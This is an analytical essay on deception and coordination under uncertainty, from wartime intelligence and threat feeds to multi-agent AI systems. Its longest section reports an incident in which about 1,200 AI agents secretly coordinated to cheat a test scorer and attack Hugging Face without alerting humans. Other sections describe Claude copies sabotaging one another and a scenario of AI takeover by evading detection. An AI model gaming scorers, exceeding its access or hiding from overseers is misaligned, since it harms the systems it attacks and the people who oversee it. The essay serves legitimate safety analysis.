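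The Allies wanted Germany to think that the Normandy landings were a diversion. They created a largely fictitious army group in south-east England, opposite Calais, and put the American general George Patton in nominal command. Dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic supported the story, and the controlled agents reported on the army's units. On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo reported that the attack in Normandy was meant to draw German reserves away from Calais. The report reached Hitler's headquarters, and the Germans soon halted an armoured division on its way to Normandy. Other evidence had misled them too, so Garbo may not deserve all the credit. Germany kept most of the troops it had near Calais there for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

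The agents seemed to confirm each other's reports, but MI5 was the source of every report. Suppose a German analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a real army is waiting opposite Calais. Each of four agents would report the army with 60% probability if it existed and 20% if it didn't. If the agents are independent and all four report it, the analyst should be about 99% sure it exists. But if there is even a 10% chance that the enemy controls all four and would make them report the army either way, the analyst should be only about 68% sure.

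Germany flew few reconnaissance missions over England that could have exposed the fiction. The British were reading German messages and could see which lies the Germans believed. They also had to keep the plan secret from most of their own side, so a coalition that shared everything with every member would have struggled to carry it out.

Shared knowledge, which step 4 of the argument about a rogue AI treats as an advantage, can also spread an attacker's mistakes. After German intelligence accepted the false army as real, it misled commanders throughout France. Copies of an AI model that pooled their knowledge could spread a planted report in the same way, and if they all reasoned alike, perhaps none of them would doubt it.

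### Curveball

Allies can mislead each other without meaning to. In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. The Germans passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him under the code name Curveball. The number of reports made the evidence look stronger than it was, because they all came from one man.

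The Germans wouldn't let American intelligence officers question Curveball, and said that he disliked Americans. One US government doctor did meet him, in 2000, and worried that he had a drinking problem. The Defense Intelligence Agency didn't check his reliability before it distributed his reports. A senior CIA officer later said that a German official had warned him in 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The CIA's leaders denied that this warning had reached them.

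In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the trucks to the UN Security Council and cited an eyewitness, who was Curveball, and three other sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled one of those three a fabricator nine months earlier but hadn't withdrawn his report. The United States invaded Iraq in March and never found any mobile laboratories. The CIA didn't question Curveball until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied.

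Curveball's lies alone don't explain the war, because the US government had other reasons for it. But the case shows that originator control and other rules that protect sources can prevent the recipient from finding out whether an informant is telling the truth. American readers may also have assumed that because an ally had passed the claims on, it had verified them.

### Errors in threat feeds

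Companies that subscribe to lists of threat indicators, known as feeds, face a similar problem on a larger scale. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses. Some came from services that combine reports from many organisations, which can hide who first reported an address and how they found it.

Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses to compare the feeds with, so Li and colleagues looked for entries that were almost certainly wrong or unusable. They found 33 feeds containing addresses that internet traffic couldn't have reached at the time. In 13 of those feeds, such addresses made up more than 1% of new entries. In one paid spam feed they made up 78%, though the provider had probably included them on purpose. Twenty-one feeds, some of them among the 33, listed addresses belonging to very popular websites. A company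 that automatically blocked everything on such a feed could cut its staff off from services they needed. These tests catch only obvious errors and would miss a harmless but obscure server that was wrongly listed.

Comparing feeds catches few of the remaining errors, because feeds rarely list the same addresses. For four of the six kinds of threat that Li and colleagues studied, including spam and malicious software, more than 97% of addresses appeared in only one feed. An address that only one feed lists may be a valuable discovery, a mistake or a planted report.

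Expensive feeds have the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found that the two leading vendors mentioned earlier, which tracked the same 22 attackers, had only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators in common. When both vendors listed an indicator, the slower one was about a month behind on average. In the earlier example of short-lived servers, only 5% of warnings were still useful after that long, so a defender that waited for the second vendor would usually be too late.

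Strict checking can also remove the most useful reports. In 2020 more than 4,000 volunteers joined a group to share information about online threats that exploited the COVID-19 pandemic. The group automatically checked submissions against existing security tools before adding them to a blocklist. *Helping hands* (2022) found few false alarms on the list, but at most 3.6% of the listed domains were related to COVID-19. Existing systems already covered 58% of all the listed domains but only 25% of those related to COVID-19. The check had mainly let through threats that other defenders already knew about, and the group's original contributions were the hardest to confirm.

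### Machine-written reports

In 2021 Priyanka Ranade and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than today's, could write convincing false threat reports. Ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in networks, were as likely to judge a fake report true as a real one, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026). They accepted most of the fakes. According to *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), the researchers also showed that fake reports could corrupt a system that automatically extracts knowledge from such texts.

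Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. At work, they could also check a report against their own records before acting on it. But the experiment suggests that experts can't rely on good technical writing as a sign that a report is true, and newer models write much better than GPT-2.

The largest recent flood of machine-written reports seems to have involved little deliberate deception. Many software projects invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for each real one. During 2025, people increasingly used AI to write these reports. Many of the reports described flaws that didn't exist, but the volunteers and staff who maintain the software still had to check them.

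The effect on curl, a free data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and servers, is especially well documented. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. According to the Linux news site LWN, he banned some of them, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

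The junk then largely disappeared, but the number of reports kept rising. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg said that 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI-written reports became common. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. He wrote in *ignore the slop* that by the middle of the year curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Each was hundreds of lines long, and checking them took up nearly all his working days.

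The security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had a similar experience. Its list received two or three reports a week around 2024, about ten a week in 2025 and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct, according to a maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), but the team needed more people to handle them. Different people also began to report the same bug, often on the same day and with the same AI tools. By May the duplicates had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to a message from Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

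It isn't clear how much curl gained from ending its bounty, because AI tools were improving at the same time. Reports to the kernel list, which pays no bounty, also got better, so improved tools probably explain much of the improvement at curl. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, also suspended its payments because of many invalid AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Google paused its bounty for open-source software because most automated submissions were invalid, according to a headline in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

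Even accurate reports can delay an urgent warning. Suppose a maintainer can check an average of eight reports a week, and that arrivals and checking times vary randomly, as in the simplest standard queueing model. If four reports arrive each week, the average time from arrival to verdict is just under two days. If seven arrive, the average is a week. If more than eight arrive, the backlog keeps growing. An attacker could therefore slow a defence by sending more reports, even if nobody believes a false one.

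### Reaching agreement despite liars

Some shared channels have no trusted centre, so members have to compare what they have heard. A liar can exploit this by telling different members different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the number of members a group needs to reach agreement despite such lies.

Lamport and colleagues imagined generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. They proved that without signatures, a group can guarantee this despite *f* traitors only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members.

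Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Anna to attack, and Ben, the other lieutenant, tells her he was ordered to retreat. Either Ben is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and Anna can't tell which. She has to attack if the commander is loyal, and since she can't rule that out, she must always follow the order he gives her directly. The same is true of Ben. A traitorous commander can therefore split them by ordering Anna to attack and Ben to retreat.

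A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one has two true copies of the order and at most one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three messages, so they make the same choice.

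The same method works with more traitors, but it becomes expensive.

| Liars | Members needed | Rounds of messages | Messages to agree on one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

Later methods need far fewer messages. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the 3*f* + 1 limit, so three generals can cope with one traitor. If the commander signs "attack" for Anna and "retreat" for Ben, they can show each other the orders and see that he is a traitor. They then follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating.

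This result assumes that messages arrive reliably and that a general can tell when one is missing. In 1988 Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved that if messages can be delayed for an unknown time, a group again needs 3*f* + 1 members, even with signatures. The other members can't tell an honest member whose message is late from a liar who sent nothing.

A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it, but not that the message is true. Germany could have verified that Garbo's reports came from Garbo, and the reports about Curveball did come from German intelligence. The AI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 also adopted signatures, which had the same limitation. Lamport and colleagues describe a similar problem in computers, where a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading. Their method only ensures that every working processor uses the same reading,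 so they recommend several separate sensors for important readings.

### Which scout is lying?

An AI model that relies on other agents' reports has to decide which of them to believe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of this. A model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a simulated world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts reported on different but overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing when reports conflicted.

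Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averaged every scout's report and one that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. In the route-choosing task, accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models, from a less capable line, fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, so this weakness may shrink.

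Making models more suspicious of everyone wouldn't be enough, because a more suspicious model might catch more liars but also ignore more members who were right when everyone else was wrong. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents often reached the wrong answer because they didn't give enough weight to a fact that only one member knew.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the liar had no accomplices. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a response on the forum LessWrong, suggests trying 30 to 50 sources, some of which collude on a false story. Its author expects models to do better at first as they get more evidence, then fail once the group of liars is large enough. A listener that believes the majority needs at least 2*f* + 1 reports on each fact to be safe from *f* colluding liars. Adding sources therefore helps only if the liars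 can't add them just as easily. A rogue AI that could open many convincing accounts might outnumber the honest members of a channel that anyone can join.

### What checking costs

Defenders can check reports in several ways, but most checks add delay.

| Defence | Delay or other cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Require a signature | Setting up keys, then almost no delay | Lies and mistakes by the real sender |
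| Require a working demonstration | Sender's time to build it, recipient's time to run it | Real but unimportant bugs |
| Wait for a second source | About a month for the two threat vendors | Sources that repeat or work with each other |
| Rely on the sender's record | Slow acceptance of newcomers | A patient liar, or an intruder using a trusted account |
| Question the original source | Negotiating access, and risk to the source | A well-prepared liar |
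| Have an expert review it | Hours of work, plus time in the queue | Convincing fakes |

A demonstration works especially well for software flaws, because the recipient can see the program fail, whereas nobody can offer the same kind of proof for a planned terrorist attack. The Linux project now requires a demonstration with AI-assisted reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

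AI can do some of the checking, but it makes mistakes. In May 2026 a scan of curl with an earlier Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and concluded that one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Another batch of 45 AI findings included one whose recommended change would have created the flaw it described. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of research on threat intelligence, calls for tools that check the claims in a shared file as well as its format.

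A sharing group can also score members by their past accuracy. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing each contribution with a trusted reference collection. New threats won't be in that collection, so a machine-learning model has to assess them by their similarity to old ones. Its assessments are least reliable for the unfamiliar attacks that defenders most need to hear about.

A defender can avoid some of the delay by matching the amount of checking to the harm a false report could do. Suppose ignoring a true warning would do 100 units of harm. If wrongly blocking an obscure server would do 1 unit, blocking is worthwhile if the warning has more than about a 1% chance of being true. If the address belongs to a service that thousands of websites use, and wrongly blocking it would do 400 units, the chance has to be above 80%. The defender can therefore block the obscure server immediately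 and restore access if the report turns out to be false, but should investigate before blocking the shared service.

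## How 1,200 AI agents organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each with its own task. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to organise, so the incident is unusually good evidence of how copies of a model behave when no person coordinates them.

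The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside investigators Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

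### A problem in common

Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible, because the flaw didn't lead to the data. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board, so they came up at nearly 50 times the rate of the others.

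Agents stuck on these tasks all needed a general way to cheat the automatic scorer. They also lost little by helping each other, since one agent could pass without lowering another's score. Helping each other is much harder for rival banks. The investigators noticed no free riding, and agents often shared discoveries that had no clear use for their own tasks.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the messages that the investigators' software could classify, excluding files, just over half shared information or replied to someone, and about a quarter asked for something. Only about 5% were explicit attempts to coordinate, such as assignments, plans, holds or vetoes.

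### Assignments and volunteers

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself to the founder. The founder sent it notes on the work so far and handed over the research. The new agent soon became the board's main coordinator, reasoning that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything".

This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July as other agents took on the same role. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

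Some of this delegation went down several levels. To learn how the scorer worked, the coordinator put long-running agents in charge of experiments and told them to recruit agents with little budget left. A recruit's experiment could ruin its own task, and any results would reach the board only after the recruit had finished and shut down. One recruit, with help from about half a dozen agents, revealed a detail of how the scorer ran.

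Some recruits needed persuading. One agreed to an experiment that would probably make its task unwinnable, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. A recruit with a large budget left also hesitated but gave in, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Both recruits thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen the answer in a forbidden way.

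That belief meant the agents thought they were giving up little. Suppose a recruit still has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment has a 5% chance of raising 100 other agents' chances by ten percentage points each. By running the experiment, the recruit gives up 0.02 of a pass and gains the others 0.5 of a pass on average. An agent would find this worthwhile if it cared about another's pass just over 4% as much as its own. The sacrifices are therefore evidence of some regard for peers, but they don't show that the agents put the group first. The agent that first proposed these experiments set one up for itself, then removed it minutes before submitting its task because it judged the risk too high.

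The coordinator couldn't punish an agent that refused. Like Foch in 1918, it depended on others' consent, but unlike him it had no governments behind it. The agents had unity of effort with some habits of command, and this sometimes worked well. In one team, only a file's owner was supposed to change it. When one file disappeared and its owner stopped answering, a colleague with a copy hesitated to break the rule. It checked how the team had handled an earlier case of an agent not answering, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

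Another agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to private data. A peer vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The first agent dropped the plan, although the peer was probably taking part in the attack.

### Duplicated work and ignored holds

The main board duplicated one that other agents had started about five hours earlier by a different method. The main board's founder didn't know about the earlier one. The coordinator later complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

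Agents also invented mailboxes twice. By the evening of 9 July the board's main list was so long that one agent created a separate place for its own messages and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Within minutes it looked for a colleague's mailbox so it could reply, but the colleague didn't have one because the convention hadn't spread. The earliest clear case of an agent copying the idea came about eight hours after that, some 13 hours after the first mailbox, even though nearly all the agents were copies of one model and could read the same board.

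Urgent warnings could spread much faster. When an agent tried to force its own computing environment to restart and never came back, others took about ten minutes to conclude that the damage was permanent and tell everyone not to repeat the test. Such a warning is immediately useful to anyone who reads it, whereas a mailbox is useful only if other agents adopt it too.

The rules for shared equipment worked less reliably. An agent could post a "hold" to ask others to wait, but one agent that was obeying a hold noted that many others were violating it. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its hold, so a job it had planned would run the wrong thing. It decided to restore the files and post a veto. A third agent proposed a risky action and promised to stop if anyone objected. It waited only about 40 seconds, received no reply, and went ahead.

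On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Anyone could use any name on the board, so agents began signing important messages cryptographically. Within about three hours, 19 of them had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

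Human organisations have all of these problems too, and most of the problems can arise without conflicting aims. The agents that ignored holds may have wanted the same outcome as those that posted them. But they had different information, were working at the same time and had no superior who could settle a dispute. Step 4 of the argument about a rogue AI, that unity removes most delay, was therefore only partly true here. The copies didn't lose time negotiating whether to share information, but they still had to work out who was doing what.

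### Why nearly all of them joined the attack

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed that it worked. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, the share taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack.

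The original coordinator sent some assignments but didn't lead the attack. Other agents took over that role and divided the work into "lanes". An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour suggests that orders were a minor reason for joining.

| Some of the reasons agents expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
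| Find task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, the agents rushed into the attack less out of obedience than because hundreds of them heard the same news while stuck on the same kind of problem.

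The 90% figure also describes a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. Most of those had probably started looking for a way to cheat before they found the board. An agent that gave up on its task, or solved it honestly, had much less reason to use it.

A few agents refused to join. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI misbehaviour, quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added "We won't". Others limited what they did, including one that kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

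No agent in the investigators' records alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would is about 6 in a million. Evidently, either their decisions were not independent or each agent's chance was far below 1%. Some agents saw no way to reach a person, and one decided that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task. The records don't support Tom Davidson's hope that AI conspirators would inform on each other, though these agents had no reward to gain by informing.

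### The fall in activity

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

Many ordinary members stopped as well as the leaders, which makes it harder to conclude that the group needed its leaders to function. The attack had also produced little that was useful for cheating the scorer, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. On 13 July another agent was already directing others and signing its instructions, which suggests that leaders were fairly easy to replace.

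### A mistake they shared

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They could have passed by submitting these answers, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the published paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check this.

Much of the next few days' work, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, therefore went into getting past an obstacle that didn't exist. The founder passed the error to the coordinator along with its other findings, and the coordinator organised hundreds of agents around it. Agents shut down once they had submitted an answer, so none could report that a simple submission had worked. A group of strangers with different training might have included more who were willing to doubt the check or test it early.

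The fake Allied army of 1944 misled German commanders in much the same way, but no enemy planted the agents' false belief. If an attacker's copies all draw the same wrong conclusion from the same document, the error does the attacker more harm because they act together.

The investigators concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. But the group hadn't found a general way past the scorer by 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

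### Civilisation, prompt loops or training

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* said of the agents, "They built an organization." The Dwarkesh Podcast went further and described three secret AI "civilizations" that arose one after another at OpenAI between May and July.

Cotra was also alarmed. After the investigation she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, then gain control as the company gave more of its work to AI. Her six-month forecast covered only the ability to keep a hidden operation running, not a takeover.

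The incident supports part of Cotra's argument, because the agents cooperated on a large scale and their projects continued after individual agents had stopped. The later steps of the argument depend on hiding from people for a long time, which these agents rarely tried to do. They often reasoned about avoiding automatic security checks but seldom about human investigators. Cotra thinks they could easily have done more to deceive people if they had focused on it, but the incident didn't test this.

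The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* that the reality was more mundane. He first explained the swarm as a way of managing prompts, in which one program splits a long job into steps and starts a fresh loop for each. That describes many coding tools but not this incident. On 1 September he corrected the piece, accepting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops. He also noted that, according to others, the model was reportedly tuned for cooperation, which might have made the communication "somewhat expected".

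Newport's other objection still holds after the correction. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and it may imitate science fiction about rebellious machines, so lines about sacrifice are weak evidence of anything like loyalty. The record of what agents did is stronger evidence, and it shows that they handed over notes, abandoned a plan after a veto and ran experiments that ended their own runs. Saying that agents "believed" in the scorer's extra check is also useful, because it explains why those with correct answers kept working.

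The writer Venkatesh Rao suggests a position in between, in which the agents' language can help drive their behaviour without accurately describing its causes. For example, a hold works if agents that read the word "hold" then wait, whatever is happening inside the model.

OpenAI's account of the training helps explain why the agents cooperated. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It provided an official collaboration tool, meant for a few helpers working on parts of one job. During training, agents sometimes communicated through improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

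So the agents had learned to look for partners and work with them. Nobody had trained them to run an organisation of hundreds with separate tasks and no manager, and that part may count as emergent. But a model with different training might have ignored the board. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one line in the settings listing a shared message board was enough to start agents coordinating on it. No agent shared an access key there, though, because none of the 233 agents that held one opened the board.

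Another reconstruction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), attributes the harm to many smaller acts of misbehaviour that built on each other over thousands of runs. One agent left a file where it shouldn't have, another asked for help, and others supplied methods that a later agent used. On this view, the group could do serious damage without any single agent planning the whole attack. This explanation fits the first days of the board better than the attack itself, because during the attack coordinators were assigning work towards a common target. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats the same record as days of sustained teamwork and discusses what such agents could do if people gave them a useful problem.

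### What the investigators could check

The three investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They couldn't read all this in six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI to search and summarise it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models in the incident. It made errors that they missed for some time, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They also couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of this analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" and said that researchers lack good ways to understand the aims of AI swarms.

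The record of who said what is good, since the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. Claims about motives and the share of assignments are much less firm because they depend more on the AI's judgement. OpenAI removed some details to protect its intellectual property, and nobody outside the company could question the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

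The investigation also stopped at 13 July. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of one of the company's systems. Work can therefore pass from one model to another even if the agents that started it have stopped and never planned a handover.

### Agents with a task and an AI with a plan

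These agents were trying to pass a test, and most would have had no use for the board once they passed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as here, and a true rogue AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations becomes more dangerous when many copies fall into it together. Many classic scenarios instead assume an AI that secretly pursues the same goal in every situation.

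A rogue AI with long-term aims would have reason to keep its organisation going. It could avoid some of the failures of July by settling its conventions in advance, choosing coordinators and preparing for their loss. But it would also face opponents who knew it was there. For most of that week, nobody was trying to disrupt the board. A defender could have posted false orders there under any agent's name until the signatures appeared, and often afterwards if agents didn't check them.

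The incident is weakest as evidence about how copies behave when they want incompatible things. An AI planning for years might have to decide which copies keep running, which get scarce computing power and whose strategy the others follow. In July, any agent could pass its test without making another fail. The closest they came to a real conflict was over shared files, when some agents overwrote each other's work.

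## Whether copies of one AI model cooperate

The July 2026 agents had little reason to work against each other. In other experiments, researchers gave copies of one model tasks that they couldn't all complete, and the copies often did work against each other.

### Same weights, different goals

All copies of a model use the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they have the same skills and similar habits of reasoning. They have no careers to protect or countries to serve, and one copy can write down a discovery for all the others to read. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems may find it easier than people to prove that they are telling the truth, partly because another machine can inspect their code.

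Copies might also cooperate because they expect to think alike. In the earlier game between two banks, each bank gets 3 if both share and 0 if both withhold. If only one shares, it loses 2 and the other gets 5. Suppose two copies with separate goals play this game, and each thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*. Sharing then has an expected value of 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) and withholding 5(1 − *q*), so sharing is better if *q* is above 70%. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and withholding gets a copy 2 more whatever the other does.

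Copies of one model may not cooperate, because a copy often gets its goal from its instructions. If two people each tell a copy to book them the last seat on a train, the copies will probably behave identically, but only one can succeed. Copies may also have read different things. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as a single AI mind, notes that simultaneous copies can hold contradictory beliefs.

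Hammond and colleagues point out that even copies with a common goal may lack the time or means to tell each other everything. Copies of a rogue AI would also have to hide their messages from anyone watching.

It is also unclear what a copy would consider itself to be. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes experiments with six possible answers: the weights, the single running instance, the collective of instances, the lineage of successive versions, the character, and the model together with the software around it. A copy might accept a shutdown that would help the others if it identified with the weights, but resist it if it identified with its own instance.

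Identical behaviour, shared goals and a command structure are therefore distinct. Copies behave identically if they do the same thing in the same situation. They share goals if they aim for the same outcome even in different situations, and they have a command structure if one copy can settle disagreements and the rest obey it. Step 4 of the argument about a rogue AI requires shared goals, but running the same model ensures only that copies behave similarly.

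### Copies with conflicting tasks

In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's work. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two of the older models, ended either with one copy locking the others out or without a settlement. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, sometimes after one had locked the others out and then let them back in.

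In many of the successful episodes, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which language performed best, and the copies whose languages lost gave up their assigned tasks. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour it, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

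Having identical weights didn't prevent conflict between the copies. It may have made peace easier, but Anthropic tested only groups of identical copies, so it had no groups of different models to compare them with.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied milder conflicts. They gave each user a separate agent, all running the same model, and made the agents share something scarce, such as a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. The agents could message each other. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served all the users.

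| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

The first two rows show results as a share of the best achievable outcome. The third row shows how often agents both booked an urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient they displaced. In that test, facts about the urgent patient arrived over several calls.

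Passivity seems to explain much of the gap. In the budget test, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient in the clinic, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. These agents didn't act on what they knew, much like the CIA officers who read the cables about the hijackers.

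These failures were fairly easy to fix. Adding a team leader improved the Claude teams' results in the budget test. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all scenarios from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A rogue AI could instruct its copies the same way if it foresaw the problem.

How aggressively copies treat each other depends on the model. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or cut back another agent's jobs without consent, while GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per episode. Models also differ in the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the game between the banks. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than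 the model's size or reasoning ability. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of the twelve models cooperated at a rate within the 20–50% range typical of people, as each either cooperated far more often or never cooperated.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were more likely to free ride when a group needed contributions for something that benefited everyone.

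Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether copies of a model act differently when they know they are facing themselves. Four copies of one model played a 20-round game. In each round, every copy received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each contributed point returned 0.4 to the giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The researchers told the copies in half the games that they were playing against themselves, and in the other half that they were playing against other AI agents.

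Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to favour the common good gave up to 2.5 points more per round when told they were playing with copies of themselves. Copies of Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less in the same situation. The difference was statistically significant in only seven of the twelve comparisons across the four models, and in none of those for GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the results suggest that copies of a model don't automatically cooperate with each other.

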